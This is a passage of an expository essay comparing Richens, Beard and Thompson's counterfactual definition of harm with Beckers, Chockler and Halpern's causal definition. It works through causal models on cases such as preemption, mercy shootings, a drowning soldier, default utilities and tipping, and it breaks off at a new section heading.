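# Two Formal Definitions of Harm: Beckers, Chockler and Halpern versus Richens, Beard and Thompson

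## What are the two definitions, and what problem do they try to solve?

Doctors are taught to first do no harm, John Stuart Mill based his defence of liberty on the idea of harm, and a claimant who sues for negligence has to show that she was harmed. Yet philosophers disagree about what it means to harm a person. In 2022 two groups of researchers each proposed a mathematical definition, precise enough that anyone with a full description of a case could calculate whether harm occurred. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a chosen default action. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, ask whether an act caused an outcome that falls below a default level of well-being. The definitions are known by the researchers' initials, RBT and BCH.

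Both groups had automated decisions in mind. Beckers and colleagues point out that a driverless car has no informal understanding of harm to rely on, and they found more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act. Richens and colleagues worried about algorithms that learn only from outcomes, because such an algorithm treats a patient's death the same way whether the disease or the doctor caused it.

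### The comparative account and its two problems

The best-known philosophical view of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an act harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. This account has clear advantages. It defines harm without a list of bad things, and it does not count a patient's death as a harm done by the doctor if the patient would have died anyway.

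In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley argued, in a paper titled "Doing Away with Harm", that the counterexamples to the comparative account look fatal. He thought no better of its rivals. Harm was "a Frankensteinian jumble", he wrote, and philosophers should replace it with notions that behave better. Two of the problems struck him as very serious:

- **Preemption.** One cause produces a bad outcome that a backup cause would otherwise have produced, so the victim is no worse off for the act, and on the comparative account nobody harmed him.
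- **Failing to benefit.** A man who decides to keep his golf clubs instead of giving them to a friend leaves the friend worse off than the gift would have, so on the comparative account he harmed the friend, when all he did was not make a present.

The account misses the harm in cases of preemption and wrongly counts the golf clubs case as harm. Simply making the test easier or harder to pass will fix one error but make the other worse.

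Neither group followed Bradley's advice to abandon the notion of harm. Both thought much of the confusion came from terms that philosophers had left undefined. Beckers and colleagues complain that the literature on "causing harm" never formally defines "cause", and Richens and colleagues make much the same complaint. Both groups also noticed that the puzzle cases about harm are the same ones that causation researchers had argued over for years. Those researchers had a tool for handling them, the causal model.

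### Causal models, worked on a theft

A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that give each variable's dependence on the others. The simplest useful example is a thief who takes Bob's golf clubs, with nobody else involved. Let A be 1 if the thief robs Bob and 0 if he does not. Let B be 1 if Bob ends up with his clubs and 0 if he does not. The equation for B is

$$B = 1 - A.$$

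A depends on the thief's need for money and the emptiness of the car park. These lie outside the story, so the modeller sums them up in an external variable, U, and writes A = U. A context assigns a value to every such variable. If the equations are not circular, the context determines every other value. Here the context is U = 1, which gives A = 1 (the thief struck) and then B = 0 (Bob has no clubs).

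The equations are useful for working out what would have happened if the thief had held back. To do this, we replace the equation for A with A = 0, leave the context and the other equations unchanged, and solve again. The result is B = 1, so Bob would have kept his clubs. This operation, called an intervention, changes the act but keeps the actual context, whereas learning that a thief held back would be a reason to think the context was different, perhaps that the car park was full.

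A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened. The theft is plainly a but-for cause of Bob's loss. Lawyers use this test every day, but it fails in cases of preemption, and so researchers have looked for a wider notion, "actual causation", meaning what it takes for one particular event to have brought about another. BCH rests on a definition by Halpern, which Beckers and colleagues restate in a contrastive form, with a "rather than" on each side. Doing x rather than x′ is an actual cause of one outcome rather than another if three conditions hold:

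- AC1: x and the first outcome both really happened.
- AC2: there is some set of variables, possibly empty, such that if those variables keep the values they really took and x′ replaces x, the second outcome follows, and the second outcome excludes the first.
- AC3: the cause has no idle parts. "The thief robbed Bob while wearing a hat" is not the cause of the loss, because the robbery alone would do.

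The variables that AC2 holds at their actual values form the contingency. When the contingency is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. The theft example has no third variable to hold fixed, so the thief's act is both a but-for cause and an actual cause of Bob's loss. If a second thief were waiting behind the first, the first thief's act would still be an actual cause of the loss but no longer a but-for cause.

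### RBT: the shortfall against a default action

Richens and colleagues keep the comparative account and turn it into a number. They make one change to its wording. "Had the act not been performed" suggests that the comparison is always with doing nothing, and often that is the wrong comparison. For the side effects of a medicine the natural baseline is a placebo. For a negligent doctor it is what standard practice would have been. So they let the analyst name a default action, and their Definition 3 gives the harm of an action as

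$$h(a,x,y;\mathcal{M})=\int_{y^*}\max\{0,\;\Delta(y^*)\}\;P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y;\mathcal{M}),$$

where Δ(y*) is shorthand for a difference in utility:

$$\Delta(y^*)=U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y).$$

The letter a stands for the action the agent took, and ā for the default action. The outcome that followed is y. The letter x stands for observed background facts that the action could not affect, such as a patient's medical history. Richens and colleagues call x the "context", but a context in the sense used above also fixes the unobserved background. ℳ is the causal model, and U is now a utility function, a score for how well off the person is.

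The rest of the formula concerns what would have happened under the default action. Y with subscript ā is the outcome under that action, and y* is one value it might have taken. P is the probability of that value given everything observed, including the actual outcome. The actual outcome matters because, for example, a patient's death after a treatment reveals something about her constitution, which bears on how she would have fared without the treatment. The difference Δ(y*) is how much better off she would have been with outcome y*. The formula takes the larger of this difference and zero, so cases in which the default would have left her no better off count as zero. The integral then averages the result over all possible values y*.

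RBT harm is the expected shortfall in utility relative to the default action, given what was observed, counting only the cases in which the default would have been better. A variation on the theft illustrates the last condition. Suppose that if Bob had kept his clubs, he would have played in a tournament with an even chance of winning a prize worth 10 to him or hurting his back, worth −4. Instead, he spent the afternoon at home, worth 0. The harm is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The back injury he avoided does not reduce the harm to 3, because Richens and colleagues count avoided losses separately, as benefit, with a mirror-image formula.

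The harm in the original theft is easier to calculate. The default action is not robbing, and Bob's utility is 1 with his clubs and 0 without them. If the thief had not robbed him, Bob would have kept his clubs with probability 1, so the harm is 1 × max{0, 1 − 0} = 1.

### BCH: causing an outcome below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues started from a less familiar part of the philosophical literature, the "causal" accounts of harm, which philosophers often separate from the comparative account. On a causal account, an event harms someone by causing a state that is a harm for her. The causal account closest to BCH is Thomas Bontly's contrastive version from 2016. Bontly holds that an event harms a person when that event rather than some contrasting event causes one state of affairs rather than another, and she is worse off in the first state than in the second.

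BCH is a formal version of this with an extra condition. The states of affairs become values of a single outcome variable, O, which packs together everything about the result that matters to the person. Each value has a utility between 0 and 1, written **u**. "Causes" takes on Halpern's meaning, contingencies included. The model also contains a default utility, d, the level below which an outcome can count as harm at all. An event X = x, which led to the outcome o, then harms the person if there is an alternative x′ for which both of these hold:

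- H1: **u**(O = o) < d. The outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: some other outcome o′ has a higher utility than o, and the fact that X took the value x rather than x′ is an actual cause of the person's getting o rather than o′.

H2 requires that the event caused the bad outcome. H1 is an addition to Bontly's account, and it mainly prevents a failure to give a present from counting as a harm. The man who kept his golf clubs caused his friend to have none rather than a set, so H2 holds, but H1 fails if having no clubs is the friend's default. A further condition, H3, defines strict harm by requiring that the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

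Beckers and colleagues considered a simpler version of H2, in which an event harms a person whenever it causes an outcome below the default, whether or not a better outcome was possible. They rejected it because the default is sometimes unattainable. Some diseases, for example, can be cured only temporarily. A patient whose operation succeeds is still less healthy than the default, and the operation caused her condition, but it would be odd to say that the surgeon harmed her when the alternative was death.

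In the theft case, we can set the default utility to 1, since Bob can expect to keep his clubs. His actual utility is 0, so H1 holds. Robbing Bob rather than not robbing him caused him to have no clubs rather than his clubs, and he prefers having them, so H2 holds too. The thief therefore harmed Bob under both BCH and RBT.

The two definitions agree here because the inputs were the obvious ones. If robbery is the default action, the RBT harm is zero, because the robbery is then compared with itself. If d is set to 0, H1 fails. Neither definition specifies how to choose its default. Both groups describe this freedom as a strength, though each has sharply criticized the other's version of it.

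### Where the definitions part

In simple cases the two definitions are closely related. Richens and colleagues show how to derive BCH from RBT when there is one action and one outcome. They fix all the unobserved facts, so that no probabilities remain, and let utility depend only on the outcome. They then compute the RBT harm relative to each action the agent could have taken and keep the largest value. If that value is above zero and the person's actual utility is below d, BCH harm occurred. Beckers and colleagues observe that RBT without probabilities or amounts of harm is the comparative account with the default action built in as the only alternative. Most of the groups' later disagreements come from three structural differences.

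The most visible difference between the definitions is what they use as the default. In Richens, Beard and Thompson (RBT), the default concerns the cause and is an action the agent might have taken. In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (BCH), it concerns the effect and is a level of well-being, d, which need not be the exact result of any available action. Under BCH, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending her life would be disagreeing about the value of d.

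The definitions also differ in the number of alternatives they allow. RBT makes one comparison, while BCH allows any alternative in the model and requires only one that satisfies the conditions. Suppose the thief takes only Bob's putter, when he might have taken nothing or the whole bag. In RBT there is harm if the default is taking nothing and none if the default is taking the bag. In BCH the possibility of taking nothing satisfies H2, whatever else the thief had in mind. But almost any act has some better alternative if the model is rich enough to include it. BCH therefore relies mostly on H1 to separate harm from a failure to benefit, whereas RBT relies on the choice of the default action.

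The definitions also differ in their notion of causation. Definition 3 uses only but-for causation, which means changing the action, letting everything downstream change with it, and comparing the outcomes. BCH also allows contingencies, which hold some of those downstream events as they actually were. For cases that need something similar, Richens and colleagues extend their definition to path-specific harm, which follows an action's effect only along certain causal routes. In RBT the analyst chooses those routes, while in BCH any contingency that yields a better outcome is enough.

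RBT's definition also gives a quantity of harm, while BCH's gives a yes or no. This is less of a disagreement than it seems, because Beckers and colleagues address amounts of harm in a companion paper. They hold that one must settle whether there was harm before asking how much.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which studies what an observer can infer about an AI system's choices, treats BCH as the standard example of a causal rather than a counterfactual account of harm. The label is roughly fair and fits the definition's philosophical origins, but BCH also relies on counterfactuals. Halpern's definition of a cause consists largely of questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and H2 compares the utility of the actual outcome with that of a counterfactual one. Richens and colleagues had already argued against causal accounts in general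 that saying only "A causes B" hides the counterfactual comparison without removing it.

### The exchange from 2022 to 2026

Richens, Beard and Thompson (RBT) posted the first preprint, *Counterfactual harm*, in April 2022. One of the BCH authors attended a talk by Richens on the same material, and the three credit that talk with making them look carefully at harm. *Quantifying Harm*, the BCH paper on amounts of harm, appeared as a preprint in September. It builds on the yes-or-no definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, which followed in October. *Counterfactual harm* and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* both appeared at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

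Beckers and colleagues thank Richens for a fruitful discussion of a draft, but they also criticised RBT in print for its reliance on but-for causation and for its default actions. Richens and colleagues replied in Appendix E of their own paper, where they also offer a set of counterexamples to BCH. Their general charge is that BCH is too permissive, because an act can be an actual cause of a bad outcome without being a harm.

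The conference version of *Quantifying Harm* followed in 2023 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. A year later, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) replied to Appendix E in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, which expands their first paper for the journal *Minds and Machines*. It leaves H1 and H2 unchanged. The new material includes an argument that RBT confuses harm with blame, since a forest fire can harm people even though nobody thinks the fire did wrong.

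An extended version of *Quantifying Harm* followed in 2026, again as a preprint. It seems not to have reached a journal yet, since Watson and Beckers still cited it as a preprint in their November 2026 paper, *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. In that paper they use RBT's measure, with no treatment as the default action, to ask when a doctor should treat a patient whom the treatment might harm. They leave aside the philosophical objections to that default.

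## Does an act harm someone who would have suffered anyway?

Suppose Alice shoots Bob dead a moment before a fireball would have killed him. Intuitively, she harmed him, even though he was about to die anyway. *First do no harm* (2022), an early version of the paper Richens, Beard and Thompson later called *Counterfactual harm*, explained this by dividing Bob's life into time steps and giving him one unit of utility for each step he was alive. If Alice doesn't shoot, Bob gets two units before the fireball arrives. If she shoots, he gets one, so the harm is 1. They left out the years after the fireball because Bob would not have lived them in either case.

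Counting time works here, but it makes the harm only as large as the gap in time. Beckers and colleagues discuss an example of Bradley's in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. A millisecond of lost life does not seem a good measure of how much the heart attack harmed him. To avoid this problem, BCH uses contingencies, and the published version of RBT uses path-specific harm.

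### A robbery with a second thief waiting

In the published version, Alice robs Bob, and if she had not, Eve would have robbed him instead. Let A be 1 if Alice robs him, E be 1 if Eve does, and B be 1 if Bob keeps his belongings. A simple model of the case needs two equations:

$$E = 1 - A, \qquad B = (1 - A)(1 - E).$$

Alice robbed Bob, so A = 1, E = 0 and B = 0. Let Bob's utility equal B, and let the default action be not robbing him. If we set A to 0, Eve robs him instead, so E = 1 and B is still 0. Bob would have been no better off under the default, so the harm under Definition 3 is max{0, 0 − 0} = 0. Since Eve did nothing, nobody harmed Bob by this calculation, even though he was robbed.

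Richens and colleagues get a different answer by separating the routes by which Alice's act affects Bob. It affects him directly, because she takes his things, and indirectly, because Eve stays away when Alice gets there first. Their Definition 9, path-specific harm, lets the analyst block a route. A variable at the end of a blocked route responds to what Alice actually did, while the rest of the model responds to the default action. If we block the route through Eve, her equation still receives A = 1 and gives E = 0, but Bob's equation receives A = 0. So B = (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 1, and the harm is 1 − 0 = 1. This is the direct harm of the robbery. Definition 3 leaves every route open and gives the total harm, which is 0.

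The BCH definition counts the act as harm without our having to specify any routes. We set the default utility to 1 because Bob can expect to keep his belongings. His actual utility is 0, so H1 holds. H2 holds too, because Bob keeps everything if we hold Eve's inaction fixed and change A to 0. Likewise, Batman lives if we remove the heart attack while holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him.

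Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, reject both the comparative and the causal accounts, but they too think that an act can harm someone even if a backup would have harmed her anyway. They point out that a stock market crash can damage the economy even if some other event would otherwise have damaged it just as badly. On their view, to harm someone is to adversely affect her well-being, and they do not analyse "adversely affect" further. This gives the natural answer about Alice, but it does not provide a way to calculate harm.

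### Who chooses the routes?

Beckers and colleagues object that RBT has no rule for choosing which routes to block. An analyst who can get either 0 or 1 for the same robbery has "a significant extra degree of freedom to tailor the results obtained". They also note that blocking the right route can reproduce the effect of a BCH contingency, as in the robbery, but they doubt that this will always work.

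Richens and colleagues reply that the question must specify which routes count. Statisticians already do this when they measure the effects of a treatment. In a drug trial where the patients who get no drug receive additional care, "How beneficial is the drug?" could mean how much better the treated patients do than the others, or how much better they would do if the difference in care were removed. Each question has a definite answer, but the formula for a treatment effect doesn't determine which one is meant. Richens and colleagues think "Did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous in the same way.

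This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it is less helpful to anyone who has to decide whether an act was harmful. Alice's lawyer would ask about total harm and Bob's lawyer about direct harm, and both would calculate correctly. Richens and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that the intrinsic harm of an act such as robbery excludes effects that occur through other people's actions. This rule resolves the robbery case but does not cover the fireball or the cannonball, since neither is a person.

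BCH also requires the modeller to make choices. In the heart attack case, the model has to include a variable for whether the cannonball killed Batman, separate from the variable for whether it hit him. If the model records only whether he had a heart attack, whether the ball hit him and whether he died, there is no fact to hold fixed that would let him survive, and the heart attack is no longer a cause of his death by itself. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can argue about such choices, but say that no debate about harm can begin until someone has made the causal structure explicit. On their view, then, people should argue about the model. That seems better than arguing about which routes to block, because a dispute about variables is at least partly a dispute about what happened, whereas two analysts can agree on everything that happened and still block different routes.

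### Harm that prevents something worse

Richens and colleagues built a pair of cases that puts their own reply under more strain. In one, Alice steals a little from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing more. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots him to spare him that. Apart from the labels, the two causal models are identical. Give Bob a score of 2 if both women leave him alone, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve acts:

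$$E = 1 - A, \qquad Y = 2 - A - 2E.$$

| | Alice | Eve | Bob's score | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | acts | does nothing | 1 | |
| Total harm: Eve responds to the change | does nothing | acts | 0 | max{0, 0 − 1} = 0 |
| Direct harm: Eve stays as she was | does nothing | does nothing | 2 | max{0, 2 − 1} = 1 |

Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft, so Alice harmed Bob, and total harm for the shooting, so she did not. They argue that always using the same kind of harm would give the wrong answer in one of the two cases. They choose total harm for the shooting because Alice's purpose in firing was to affect what Eve would do. They also cite psychological research in which people were more likely to attribute harm to an agent who caused it directly than to one who caused it as a side effect. That research may show that people care how harm is caused, but it does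 not support choosing total harm here, since Alice's bullet killed Bob directly.

The appeal to Alice's reasons oddly makes harm depend on the shooter's motive. Suppose Bob was shot instead by an enemy who had never heard of Eve. The equations and the outcome would be the same, but the reason for choosing total harm would no longer apply. The enemy would then harm Bob and Alice would not, though both fired the same shot and spared him the same torture. Beckers and colleagues cite the mercy shooting as a case where RBT relies on moral intuitions to settle a question about harm.

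Their own answer to such cases is H3, the extra condition for strict harm. Let o″ be the outcome that would have followed the alternative act x′ with nothing held fixed. H3 requires that

$$\mathbf{u}(O=o)\le\mathbf{u}(O=o'').$$

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between harm and strict harm with a driverless car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It will crash in 8 seconds, and the manufacturer assumes that Bob, the driver, needs 10 seconds to take control. The car therefore steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob. The injury has a utility of 0.5, the collision 0, and no injury 1, which is also the default. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than the default. H2 holds because, if we hold fixed the fact that the two cars did not collide, Bob would have been unhurt had his car not steered into the fence. H3 fails because, with nothing held fixed, he would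 have hit the other car, which is a worse outcome. So the driverless car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

Bob might object that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If the modeller adds that option, and Bob is right that he could have swerved, then an alternative satisfies all three conditions and the car strictly harmed him. BCH does not determine which model is right.

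We can also apply H3 to RBT's pair, though the result here is calculated from the conditions rather than quoted from either group. If we halve the scores so that they run from 0 to 1, and set the default utility at the best outcome, 1, the numbers match those of the driverless car. Bob's actual utility is 0.5, so H1 holds. If we hold Eve's inaction fixed and remove Alice's act, his utility is 1, so H2 holds. If we let Eve respond, his utility is 0, so H3 fails. In both the theft and the shooting, Alice therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

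This seems about right for the shooting, since Alice did something terrible to Bob and had a good reason. It seems less satisfactory for the theft. Beckers and colleagues think that people who cause harm but not strict harm can sensibly argue that the alternative was worse, and a thief who knew nothing about Eve can now use this defence. To explain why she should not be excused, we need to ask what she knew and intended, and BCH leaves those questions to a theory of blame. A modeller could instead lower the default utility to 0.5 for the shooting alone, so that H1 fails and there is no harm, but that would be another way of tailoring the result.

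The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* drops H3 to simplify the exposition, on the grounds that it rarely plays a role. Harm and strict harm differ only when an act prevents something worse and some contingency would have led to something better. That may be rare, but it happens in the driverless car case that opens *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues also describe a case that BCH seems to misclassify as harm. A soldier is drowning in a river while his officer, who has a responsibility to help if he can, stands on the bank. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second if he does not. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

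Let R be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, S₁ and S₂ be 1 if the first and second sharpshooters fire, and L be 1 if the soldier lives:

$$S_1 = R, \qquad S_2 = 1 - R, \qquad L = R(1 - S_1)(1 - S_2).$$

A rescue attempt would have failed because the first sharpshooter would have fired, so the total harm of staying on the bank is 0. The direct harm is also 0, because the second sharpshooter still kills the soldier if both sharpshooters act as they actually did.

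Under BCH, however, we may hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, and let the second respond as usual. If R then changes to 1, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives, so H2 holds. H1 holds too, because the default utility must be higher than the utility of death for the second sharpshooter to count as having harmed the soldier. BCH therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier by not attempting a hopeless rescue. Richens and colleagues admit that they could get the same result by blocking only the route through the first sharpshooter, but say this is not the harm we want to know about.

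In 2024 Beckers and colleagues replied with a simpler case. Two soldiers are waiting for an officer to tell them whether to shoot a possible enemy. One is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders, so the victim dies either way. It sounds fine to say that the officer caused the death if he orders them to shoot, but much less plausible if he refrains, even though the causal structure is the same. Beckers and colleagues say that actual causation is "not yet a fully solved problem", and that a common remedy is to add norms to the analysis, since giving an order to kill is normatively different from not giving one. They then set the issue aside because it is not specific to harm.

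In their reply, Beckers and colleagues accept that there is a problem but place it in the definition of cause rather than the definition of harm. Richens and colleagues think the officer on the river bank caused the death without harming anyone. Beckers and colleagues suggest that it is doubtful whether such a person is a cause at all. If they are right, a better theory of causation could replace Halpern's in H2, and the rest of BCH could stay as it is. But they have not supplied that theory, and until someone does, the officer still harmed the soldier under BCH. Definition 3 of RBT does not use actual causation, and it gives the expected answer here.

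Norms may also be an awkward remedy for a group that accuses RBT of confusing harm with blame, because if we need norms to decide who caused the death, we also need them to decide who harmed the victim. The norms could concern what is usual instead of what is right, but in the spy case the obvious difference between the two choices is moral. The simpler case also omits the responsibility to help that the officer at the river has in the original. If either of his choices breaks a norm, it is staying on the bank, so adding norms might make him look more like a cause of the death.

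The difficulty can arise when nobody has done anything wrong. Johansson and Risberg imagine that Batman is ill and a hundred fans are queuing to cure him. Each of the first ninety-nine has a pill that would make him moderately well off. The last fan's pill also tastes of strawberries and would leave him slightly better off. The first fan gives him her pill, and if she had not, the second would have given him an identical one. Johansson and Risberg use the case against a simpler causal account, but it is also a good test of BCH. If we hold fixed the fact that fans 2 to 99 did nothing and take away the first fan's pill, the last fan gives Batman the better one. H2 therefore holds, and only the default utility can prevent a verdict of harm. It can do so here, because nobody is entitled to a pill that tastes of strawberries. But if the last pill would cure Batman completely, the others would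 leave him with a limp, and the default is full health, then by BCH's definition the first fan harmed him by giving him the only help she had.

### Is strict harm the same as RBT?

Richens and colleagues propose deriving BCH from RBT by taking the largest harm over all default actions, with a cut-off at d. They claim that the result is "essentially identical" to strict harm even when an act has several outcomes. They argue that contingencies no longer matter because H3 holds nothing fixed and implies H2.

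The claim is right except when the alternative would have been exactly as bad for the person. H3 then holds, because it requires only that the alternative would have been no worse, but it does not imply H2. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Beckers and colleagues show that, leaving the default utility aside, strict harm and the comparative account agree about any given alternative whenever the actual and counterfactual utilities differ, but can disagree when the utilities are equal.

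Preemption cases, such as the original robbery, are ties. Bob's utility is 0 whether or not Alice robs him, so the total harm is 0 whichever default action we choose. Under BCH, H1 and H2 hold as before, and H3 holds because 0 ≤ 0, so Alice strictly harmed Bob. The exception therefore covers the cases that led Beckers and colleagues to use actual causation.

They also describe a tie in which the act does change the outcome. An agent must choose which of two children will live, and either choice is equally bad overall. She saves the first child. If we hold that child's survival fixed and switch her choice, both children live, so her choice is a strict harm under BCH. Under RBT, the harm is 0. This example seems to conflict with another part of BCH. Beckers and colleagues say they use a single outcome variable so as not to intervene on its parts, and the first child's survival looks like such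 a part.

If H3 required the alternative to be strictly better, the claim of Richens and colleagues would be correct. The officer at the river would no longer count as strictly harming the soldier, who dies either way. But Alice would also no longer count as strictly harming Bob when she robs him, because he loses his belongings either way. The two utilities are equal in both cases, so no condition that compares only them can give different verdicts.

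## What should the outcome be compared with?

Both groups agree that a woman who keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to a friend normally does him no harm, but that she may harm him if he had some claim to the clubs. Each definition accounts for this difference by changing its default.

Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for his clubs. Let A be 1 if she hands over the clubs and 0 if she does not, and let Bob's utility equal A. Alice does not hand them over, so A = 0. The default action for a clerk is A = 1, so the harm is max{0, 1 − 0} = 1. If Alice were instead a friend with no obligation to Bob, the default action would be A = 0 and the harm would be max{0, 0 − 0} = 0.

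Beckers and colleagues change the default utility instead. In their example, a professional golfer has bought his reliable caddy a set of clubs at the start of every past season. If the golfer stops, he harms the caddy, because the default is now the utility of having clubs and H1 holds. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

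Bob's claim on the clerk rests on a payment, the caddy's claim rests on a habit, and the waiter's claim rests on a custom. These grounds can conflict. For example, in a shop that routinely cheats its customers, Bob would be entitled to his clubs but would have little reason to expect them. Neither group has a general rule for such cases, and the 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* leaves the question of what determines the default utility to future empirical and philosophical work. It cites an experiment by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently in high-value and low-value settings, although they knew the setting did not affect the odds. A shifting default would explain this, but so would a shifting utility function, which Rigoli and colleagues prefer.

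One advantage of a default utility is that it can be higher than any the agent could bring about. In *Quantifying Harm*, Alice's restaurant bill is 100 dollars and the customary tip is 20%, but she has only 5 dollars and cannot get more. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the default is 0.2. If Alice leaves 5 dollars, H1 holds but H2 fails, since she could not have given him more. If she leaves 1 dollar, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Under RBT, the modeller has to pick one tip as the default. If it is the customary 20 dollars, Alice causes a harm of 0.15 even when she leaves all the money she has. If it is 5 dollars, the results match BCH, but the default no longer reflects the custom.

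### The doctor who follows the guidelines

Under RBT, an agent who performs the default action does no harm. This was Beckers and colleagues' main objection in 2022. Suppose a doctor prescribes a medicine and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the condition she came in with. The doctor clearly harmed her, though by accident. But Richens and colleagues mention clinical guidelines as a possible default, and if the doctor followed them, the harm is zero under RBT. BCH counts this as harm because the patient ends up below any reasonable default and would have been better off without the medicine.

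Richens and colleagues reply that any action is trivially harmless compared with itself, just as a drug has no effect relative to the same drug. The default is a baseline for comparison, not a moral standard. A risky drug may be right to prescribe because it saves more patients than it kills, and still do harm relative to no treatment. In the allergy case, they say, the natural baseline is no treatment, because the question is what the drug did to the patient, regardless of what the doctor was expected to do. In their version the reaction is fatal, and half of such patients would have recovered untreated. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm is ½ relative to no treatment and 0 relative to following the guideline.

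This answers the charge that RBT automatically clears anyone who does the right thing, but it doesn't tell the modeller which baseline to use. In their 2024 rejoinder, Beckers and colleagues say a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one. They also point out that Richens and colleagues set out to determine whether an agent's actions caused harm, but can answer only relative to a chosen baseline. Richens and colleagues accept this, but think the context usually implies the baseline.

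Their own examples suggest that the context may not be enough to determine the baseline. When a doctor neglects to give the recommended treatment and the patient dies, they compare her inaction with the recommended treatment. When a doctor gives the recommended treatment and the patient dies of it, they compare it with no treatment. Both comparisons seem right, but the recommended treatment is the baseline only for the doctor who failed to give it. A modeller would seem to need a view already about which doctors did harm to know which baseline to choose.

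In a real dispute, the two sides may also disagree about the context. Beckers and colleagues describe an automated system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found. The patient dies. His family compares this with what would have happened after a human diagnosis. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy should count. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default utility, but RBT's default action seems to describe it better, because it specifies which alternative to compare with. The family and the hospital disagree about that alternative, even if they agree about how well off the patient should have been.

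One could restrict the choice of baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* measures the harm of a decision against a baseline decision that led to a non-harmful outcome. A similar rule would prevent the medicine that killed the patient from serving as its own baseline. But it would also rule out using no treatment as the baseline if the disease would have killed her anyway.

Another option is to have no fixed default and compare actions in pairs. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the action with better average results as harming any individual who would have done better under the other. A guideline treatment can therefore do harm however good its average results are. However, pairwise comparisons may not produce a ranking. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three tuberculosis treatments. The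 second does less harm than the first, and the third does less than the second, but when the third is compared directly with the first, it does more.

Counting the patients who do worse can rank drugs in a cycle. Suppose three types of patient are equally common and higher scores are better. Their scores are 3, 1 and 2 on drug A, 1, 2 and 3 on drug B, and 2, 3 and 1 on drug C. Two of the three types do worse on A than on B, two do worse on B than on C, and two do worse on C than on A. Comparing every drug with the same default action prevents such cycles, because each drug then gets one number for its expected harm. The modeller still has to choose that default, and a different choice may give a different ranking.

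### The golf club that would have stopped a robbery

Richens and colleagues offer their own counterexamples to the default utility. In one, Alice again keeps her golf clubs, which she has no obligation to give to Bob. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Neither Alice nor Bob knew that Eve was planning the robbery or that a club would deter her. Richens and colleagues think Alice merely failed to benefit Bob, as in the original story. Under RBT, the default action is still to keep the clubs, so the harm is 0.

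To apply BCH, we need an outcome that covers both the robbery and the clubs. Say that Bob's utility is 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if she leaves him alone and he has no clubs, and 1 if she leaves him alone and he has clubs. Eve surely harmed him, so the default must be above 0, and 0.5 is the natural choice. But H1 depends only on how Bob ended up, so it holds for Alice's choice too. H2 also holds for Alice, because Bob's utility would have been 1 if she had given him the clubs. So any default that makes Eve's robbery harmful also makes Alice's choice harmful.

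The amounts are also awkward. In *Quantifying Harm*, the harm of an act that led to outcome o, when a better outcome o′ was available in the sense of H2, is

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,\mathbf{u}(o'))-\mathbf{u}(o)\}.$$

If several outcomes are better, the modeller uses the one that gives the largest harm. For Eve, the better outcome is that she leaves Bob alone, and the harm is min(0.5, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5. For Alice, the better outcome is that she gives Bob the clubs, and the harm is min(0.5, 1) − 0 = 0.5. With these numbers, Alice harmed Bob as much by keeping her clubs as Eve did by robbing him.

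In 2024, Beckers and colleagues accepted that Alice harmed Bob in this case, but said she is not to blame. Her choice left him without clubs in the original story and led to a robbery in this one, and they think the definition should distinguish the two cases. It does so with the same default in both, because Bob falls below it only in the second. In their view, Richens and colleagues confuse harm with blame by basing the default action on Alice's obligations, which are the same in both stories.

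The reply is consistent, but it means that H1 separates harm from a failure to benefit in fewer cases than it first seemed to. It can do so only while the person is at or above the default. Once a robber or a disease has put him below it, anyone who could have helped and did not may count as having harmed him. Richens and colleagues describe a passing stranger, with no duty of care, who decides not to treat a dying patient. They say that the stranger failed to benefit the patient, which may also be morally wrong. Under BCH, the stranger harmed the patient if the default is being alive and the stranger could have saved him. Most people would probably want to keep the distinction in such cases, where help matters most.

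Varying the default utility with the context, as Beckers and colleagues allow, does not solve this problem. Alice and Eve act in the same context, so lowering the default for Alice also lowers it for Eve. A different outcome variable does not help either. If the outcome records only whether Bob has clubs, Alice's choice is harmless, but the model leaves out the robbery. The modeller could use a separate default utility for each act, setting Alice's to the utility Bob would get if she did what we normally expect of her. That would give the answer Richens and colleagues want, but only by reintroducing the default action.

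### The stolen money that came back

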